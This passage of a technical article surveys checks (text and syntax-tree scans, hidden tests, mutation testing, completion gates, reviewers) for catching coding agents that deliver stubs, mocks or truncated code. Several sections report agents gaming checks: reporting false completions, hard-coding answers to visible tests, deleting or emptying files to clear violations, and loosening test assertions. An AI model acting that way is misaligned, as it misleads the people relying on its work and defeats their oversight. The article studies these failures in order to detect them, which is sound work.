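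Speed also limits how much checking a grader can do. Advani reports that one judge call takes about four seconds, while a simple classifier trained on the words in the conversations takes about a millisecond. The classifier was also better at separating false successes from real ones, with an AUROC of about 0.83. The paper's larger claim that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes for the same amount of human review is less secure. When each method flagged 10% of cases, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. But the reported precision figures fit these numbers only if false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's sample and nearly half of the judge's. In a sample like the judge's, even a perfect grader that flagged 10% of cases would find only about a fifth of the false successes.

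## Checks that find placeholders before work is accepted

A harness can run many checks before a person or a model grader reads the work. The fastest inspect the agent's output and take well under a second. Tests take more work because someone has to write them and the harness has to run the code. Mutation testing can take the longest, since it may run the same tests hundreds of times.

### Checks that read the output

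A text scan searches for phrases such as "TODO", "in a real implementation" and "rest unchanged". It works best on elided code, because the marker is often the only trace of what is missing. It misses most stubs, because they have no comment. Many projects keep TODO notes on purpose, so the scan should cover only the lines the agent added.

A syntax-tree scan ignores comments and examines the structure of the code. This short version finds Python functions that contain nothing except `pass`, descriptions and fixed values:

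```python
import ast

def is_fixed(value):
    try:
        ast.literal_eval(value)
        return True
    except ValueError:
        return False

def looks_like_stub(function):
    for step in function.body:
        if isinstance(step, ast.Pass):
            continue
        if isinstance(step, (ast.Expr, ast.Return)):
            if step.value is None or is_fixed(step.value):
                continue
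        return False
    return True
```

A check for placeholder function bodies flags `refund` if the body is `pass` or `return {"status": "ok"}`. Like the rules for sorting C++ functions, it misses stubs that contain an `if` and flags finished functions that only need to return a constant. It also flags abstract methods.

Neither scan can find code that is no longer there, so the harness should also compare each file before and after an edit. If the shop's 1,000-line file shrinks to 41 lines, the harness can hold the edit until someone confirms it. A 20% limit on shrinkage would catch that case but not the edit that cut `refund` from seven lines to three. Comparing function names would show that the methods for placing and cancelling orders were gone, and counting syntax-tree nodes, as aider's benchmark does, would catch smaller losses. All of these checks raise false alarms when the user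 asked the agent to delete or move code.

The harness detects truncation by reading the stop reason, and it has to handle a full context window as well as `max_tokens`. False alarms are rare, although a response may reach the limit during its closing remarks, after the agent has saved a complete file. The check misses a text that ends normally but too early, so the harness also has to compare the text with its plan.

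### Five tests for one function

Suppose the shop has five tests for `refund`, which use a test database and a fake payment provider. Each test starts with a balance of $40 on order 1001 and $25 on order 1002, and recording a refund lowers that order's balance.

```python
def test_full_refund_status():
    assert refund(1001, 40)["status"] == "ok"

def test_partial_refund_status():
    assert refund(1001, 15)["status"] == "ok"

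def test_small_refund_runs():
    refund(1002, 1)

def test_full_refund_runs():
    refund(1002, 25)

def test_balance_falls():
    refund(1001, 15)
    assert db.get_order(1001).balance == 25
```

The working function passes all five tests. The stub that only returns `{"status": "ok"}` passes the first four and fails the last, because the balance is still $40. If someone removes the balance test, both functions pass every remaining test.

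Coverage, the share of lines that the tests execute, doesn't help here because it is higher for the stub than for the working function. The first four tests run the stub's only line, so its coverage is 100%. They run five of the working function's six statements, because no test triggers the error.

Adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't help either. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports weak to negligible correlations between the number of tests a model writes and the share of planted faults those tests catch. A function that lowers the balance without calling the provider would pass all five tests.

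### How much of agents' code the tests reach

A test can catch a stub only if it runs the stub. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) covers 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents. Of the 4,387 that changed code other than tests, 49.6% also changed tests. The study also measured test coverage for 213 merged Java pull requests and 1,664 merged Python ones.

| Measure | Java | Python |
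|---|---|---|
| Agents' changed lines that existing tests run | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Coverage of the change without the agent's tests, where it wrote some | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Coverage of the change with the agent's tests | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Pull requests with tests where those tests raised coverage | 35.9% | 22.5% |
| Changed lines in error-handling blocks that no test runs | 86.0% | 81.0% |

In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the changed lines. If one of these pull requests added `refund`, the function could be empty and every existing test would still pass.

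Some agents' tests added no coverage because existing tests already ran every changed line. This was true of 42.2% of the Java pull requests without a coverage gain, but only 8% of the Python ones. In 74.8% of those Python pull requests, the agent's new tests didn't run the lines it had changed. Reviewers therefore can't assume that new tests in a pull request test the new code.

The figures come only from projects that the researchers could build and run, and the Java projects were smaller than usual. The figures also overstate how well tests protect the code, because four of the five `refund` tests run the function without checking that it works.

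### Real services and hidden tests

Tang and colleagues describe a developer who asked an agent to recheck each item of a task. The agent reported that all ten items were in place and the feature worked. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column for it. A test that used the actual database would probably have failed at the same point.

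For the shop, such a test sends a refund through the provider's practice account and then checks that the refund appears there. The test fails if the program still uses `MockPayments`, as long as the test starts the program the way customers do. It is slower than a test with a mock and needs a password for the service. It also fails when the provider is offline, even if the code is correct.

Hidden tests make it harder for an agent to fit its code to the tests it can see. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set agents 30 programming tasks, from a reader for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them. For a database, one visible test might check joining two tables and another might check grouping rows, while a hidden test ran a query that did both.

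Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. Among programs under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. Program size explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, though. One agent, instead of writing a working compiler, produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests.

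Zhao and colleagues call the difference between visible and hidden test results a "reward hacking gap", but *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones doesn't by itself prove gaming. An honest programmer can write two features that work separately but clash when combined. Either way, the owner shouldn't accept the work, but the test result doesn't show whether code is missing or wrong.

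Hiding tests also withholds useful information. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares agents that could see the tests for earlier requests with agents that couldn't. Seeing them raised scores by 4 to 5 points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Agents could use the tests to find out when they had broken existing behaviour, and to learn names and conventions that later code had to follow. If a hidden test calls `refund_order` and the request doesn't mention that name, a correct function named `refund` will fail.

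### Comparison with a reference program

If an older program already does the job, the harness can give the old and new versions the same inputs and compare their outputs. *RepoZero* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, and C or C++ programs in Rust. Agents received a description of the functions and four example tests. The benchmark withheld the other test cases and counted a task as solved only if every output matched the original exactly.

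Exact matching causes false alarms when a program prints the time or a random number. To avoid this, the researchers ran the original program 20 times on each input and discarded any input whose results varied. They also banned outside packages and calls to the original language, since an agent could otherwise match the outputs by running the old program. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved 54.70% of the Python tasks and 47.58% of the C and C++ tasks. About 40% of the code that ran gave different results from the original.

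A second agent also wrote tests during the work. It ran the original program to get the right answers and sent any errors back to the coding agent. The table shows the share of Python tasks solved by DeepSeek V3.1 in two harnesses.

| Rounds of testing and repair | OpenHands-bash | Mini-SWE-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.08% | 43.76% |
| One | 36.15% | 45.67% |
| Two | 42.88% | 52.06% |

These gains may come partly from the extra attempts, because no comparison group had the same number of rounds without the correct answers. Most new features also have no older version to compare with. If the shop is replacing an old refund script, the owner could replay last year's refunds through both programs and compare balances and payments. Differences in new receipt numbers would be harmless, but any bug in the old script would count as correct behaviour.

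### Mutation testing

Mutation testing shows which faults a program's tests would miss by running them on altered copies of the program, called mutants. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) gives the standard terms. The tests kill a mutant if their results change, and otherwise the mutant survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Here are six mutants of the working `refund`, tested with and without the balance test.

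| Change to `refund` | All five tests | Without the balance test |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a refund equal to the balance | Killed | Killed |
| Return nothing at once | Killed | Killed |
| Return `{"status": "ok"}` at once | Killed | Survives |
| Skip recording the refund | Killed | Survives |
| Use a fixed receipt instead of calling the provider | Survives | Survives |
| Drop the check on the amount | Survives | Survives |
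| **Mutation score** | **67%** | **33%** |

Two mutants survive all five tests, and catching them requires a test of the practice account and a test with an excessive refund.

Running a two-minute test suite against 500 mutants one at a time would take almost 17 hours, though tools save time by running only the relevant tests. Extreme mutation testing is faster because it replaces whole function bodies instead of altering single lines. *Descartes* (2018), a tool for Java, turns a method into a stub by emptying it or making it return a constant. If the tests run the method and still pass, the method is called "pseudo-tested". *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) cites a study of 19 open-source projects in which the median share of pseudo-tested methods was 10.1%, so in a typical project a stub could replace about one method in ten without making the tests fail.

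Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, found pseudo-tested methods in all 21 Java projects they examined. Developers from three projects reviewed 101 of these methods and thought only 30 deserved more testing.

The result also depends on which constants the tool tries. For a method that returns an object, it tries only `null`, Java's equivalent of returning nothing. If the shop had only the first four tests, the two status tests would fail on that version of `refund`, so the tool would not report the function as pseudo-tested, even though the stub that returns "ok" would pass all four. To catch that stub, the shop's developers would have to add their own typical response to the list of constants.

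Mutation testing also needs a working function to start from. If the agent delivers the fixed-return stub with the first four tests, changing "ok" to another word or returning nothing makes a test fail. The stub can get a perfect mutation score because it contains so little to change. Vera-Pérez and colleagues' tool skips empty methods and those that return a literal constant, so a syntax-tree scan has to find those first.

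### Which check catches which gap

The table assumes that the harness applies each check by itself.

| Check | Stub with no logic | Fixed or special-cased answer | Mock in the shipped program | Elided code | Truncated file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text scan | If a comment mentions it | If a comment mentions it | If a name contains "mock" | If the wording is familiar | No |
| Syntax-tree scan | Yes | Plain constants only | No | Rarely | If the syntax breaks |
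| Size before and after | No | No | No | Large losses | If it replaces a longer file |
| Stop reason | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Test on the real service | Yes | Usually | Yes | If the test needs the lost code | If the test needs the lost code |
| Hidden tests | Yes | Usually | If they reach the real service | If they need the lost code | If they need the lost code |
| Reference program | Yes | Usually | If it compares payments | If the inputs need the lost code | If the inputs need the lost code |
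| Mutation testing | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | No | No |

"Indirectly" means that mutation testing can show that the tests would accept such a gap, but doesn't find the gap itself. Checks that only read the output don't reliably find a mock in the shipped program, because the code around it is complete.

### Trials of gates, instructions and reviewers

A completion gate is a step in the harness that an agent must pass before its turn can end. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) tested 17 ways of making agents check their work, using seven coding models. The table shows the average change in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points, and the cost relative to an ordinary run.

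| Design | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 |
| Gate that rejects the agent's attempt to finish | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 |
| Separate reviewing model | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 |

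These gates sent the agent back to check its own work. The reviewer was a cheaper model that started with a fresh context and could run the code but not change it. In one task, an agent wrote a search pattern that missed dates before an IP address, but the agent's own tests still passed. The reviewer tried a line with a date in that position, and the agent fixed the pattern.

This is better evidence for reviewers that run the code than for graders that only read it. But the trial used about 30 tasks from each benchmark, chosen for a range of difficulty, and effects varied between models. It also counted solved tasks, not stubs.

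A gate can test the result itself instead of asking the agent to check again. The harness in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) accepts a completion report only if a stated condition holds, such as an item being at its destination. If it doesn't hold, the agent gets up to three verification cycles within about two minutes, and then the task ends as unverified. In one condition without the gate, agents reported 21 false completions. In six of them, the agent had looked at the destination, found nothing there and reported success anyway, so asking it to check again might not have helped.

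*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) argues that a gate should be read-only, because a gate that repairs borderline work would be approving its own changes.

The evidence for written project instructions is weaker. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, cites research by Gloaguen and others on files such as AGENTS.md, which give an agent a project's rules. Agents followed the files, but success rates did not generally improve and costs rose by over 20%. Changing the prompt also seems to have little effect on test quality. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), the choice of model affected mutation scores 3.9 times as much as the choice of prompt, but explained only about 2% of the variation.

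*The Over-Mocking Problem*, an advice article for Codex users, recommends limiting each test to three mocks and making agents explain each one. It also suggests running mutation tests automatically, with a target score of 70%, and flagging test files with more than one mock for every two assertions. It reports no trial of these rules. The last rule would flag the test that mocks the missing `check_balance`, but also a sound test with one mocked provider and one assertion.

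### When the agent aims at the check

An agent that can see a check can satisfy it without doing the work. Ma and colleagues' agents passed the visible tests for a component library that their demo didn't use. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) shows how much seeing the tests can help. Models wrote faulty versions of short Python functions, and a version counted as a success only if it passed the existing tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 87.8% of the time when it saw the tests and 12.2% when it didn't. The model was told to write faults, so these rates don't show how often agents cheat, only that visible tests are much easier to get around.

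In Wynter's own experiment, an agent responded to a check by removing code. Wynter planted 31 violations of project rules, such as a data module that imported a web page's code, in 25 pull requests. Claude Code had to repair them, with or without findings from an automatic checker that Wynter's company sells. The agent often removed a violation by deleting the new file that contained it. The table shows how often this happened in 125 runs.

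| Model | Agent alone | With the checker's findings | With findings and a check for deleted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

The findings alone hardly changed the number for Sonnet, but the deletion check nearly eliminated the problem. The check made each run 13% to 42% more expensive, and Haiku got around it once by emptying a file instead of deleting it. Wynter built and inspected the 851 repairs from all set-ups that had passed automatic scoring. Four contained stubs, and 21 had kept the file but removed the feature's behaviour. Wynter suggests extending the check from files to functions.

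The commercial interest calls for some caution, and the planted defects may suit the checker. But the deletions in the "agent alone" column don't depend on the product, and the scoring program was separate from it. The experiment also shows why a gate shouldn't require agents to find a problem. When Wynter asked agents to review and fix five correct pull requests, they made unnecessary edits in 64% to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

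Agents can also loosen the tests, as they did with mock assertions in *Executable but Unfaithful*. Making the test files read-only prevents this, but the owner then has to correct any faulty test. Keeping some tests hidden also helps, unless the agent receives detailed results after every attempt, from which it could gradually work out what the tests require.

Reviewers can look for violations that tests miss. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores complete programs on tests and on a review, done mostly by a language model, that looks for broken rules and cheating solutions. The review makes up 20% of the score, so a program that passes every test by cheating could still earn 80 points out of 100. That may be reasonable for ranking agents, but in an acceptance gate a confirmed violation should block the work outright.

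Checks also become outdated. *Bounded Loops* (2026) distinguishes stale gates, which reject good work because the project has changed, from hollow ones, which still run but no longer test anything useful. Hollow gates go unnoticed because, unlike stale ones, they don't prompt complaints. If the shop moves its payment code to a new folder, a daily scan of the old folder will keep reporting no stubs. One way to detect a hollow gate is to regularly submit a known stub and confirm that the gate rejects it.

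### What the request has to include

All of these checks depend on someone deciding what the finished work should do. The five tests' author didn't require a payment, so the tests accept a `refund` that never pays anyone. A reviewing model can infer that a refund should return money, but not whether the owner also wants an email sent to the customer.

For this feature, the owner could write:

- A refund is finished when the provider's practice account shows the payment and the order's balance has fallen by the same amount.
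- A refund above the balance must raise an error and pay nothing.
- Mocks may appear only in tests.
- If any part doesn't work, the first line of the report must say so.

The first two items can become tests. The harness can check the third by searching the shipped code for mock classes and then running the program with its real settings. The last item gives the agent an acceptable way to stop when it can't finish. The owner still has to settle questions that can't be answered from the code, such as whether order 1002 is frozen or has a low balance.
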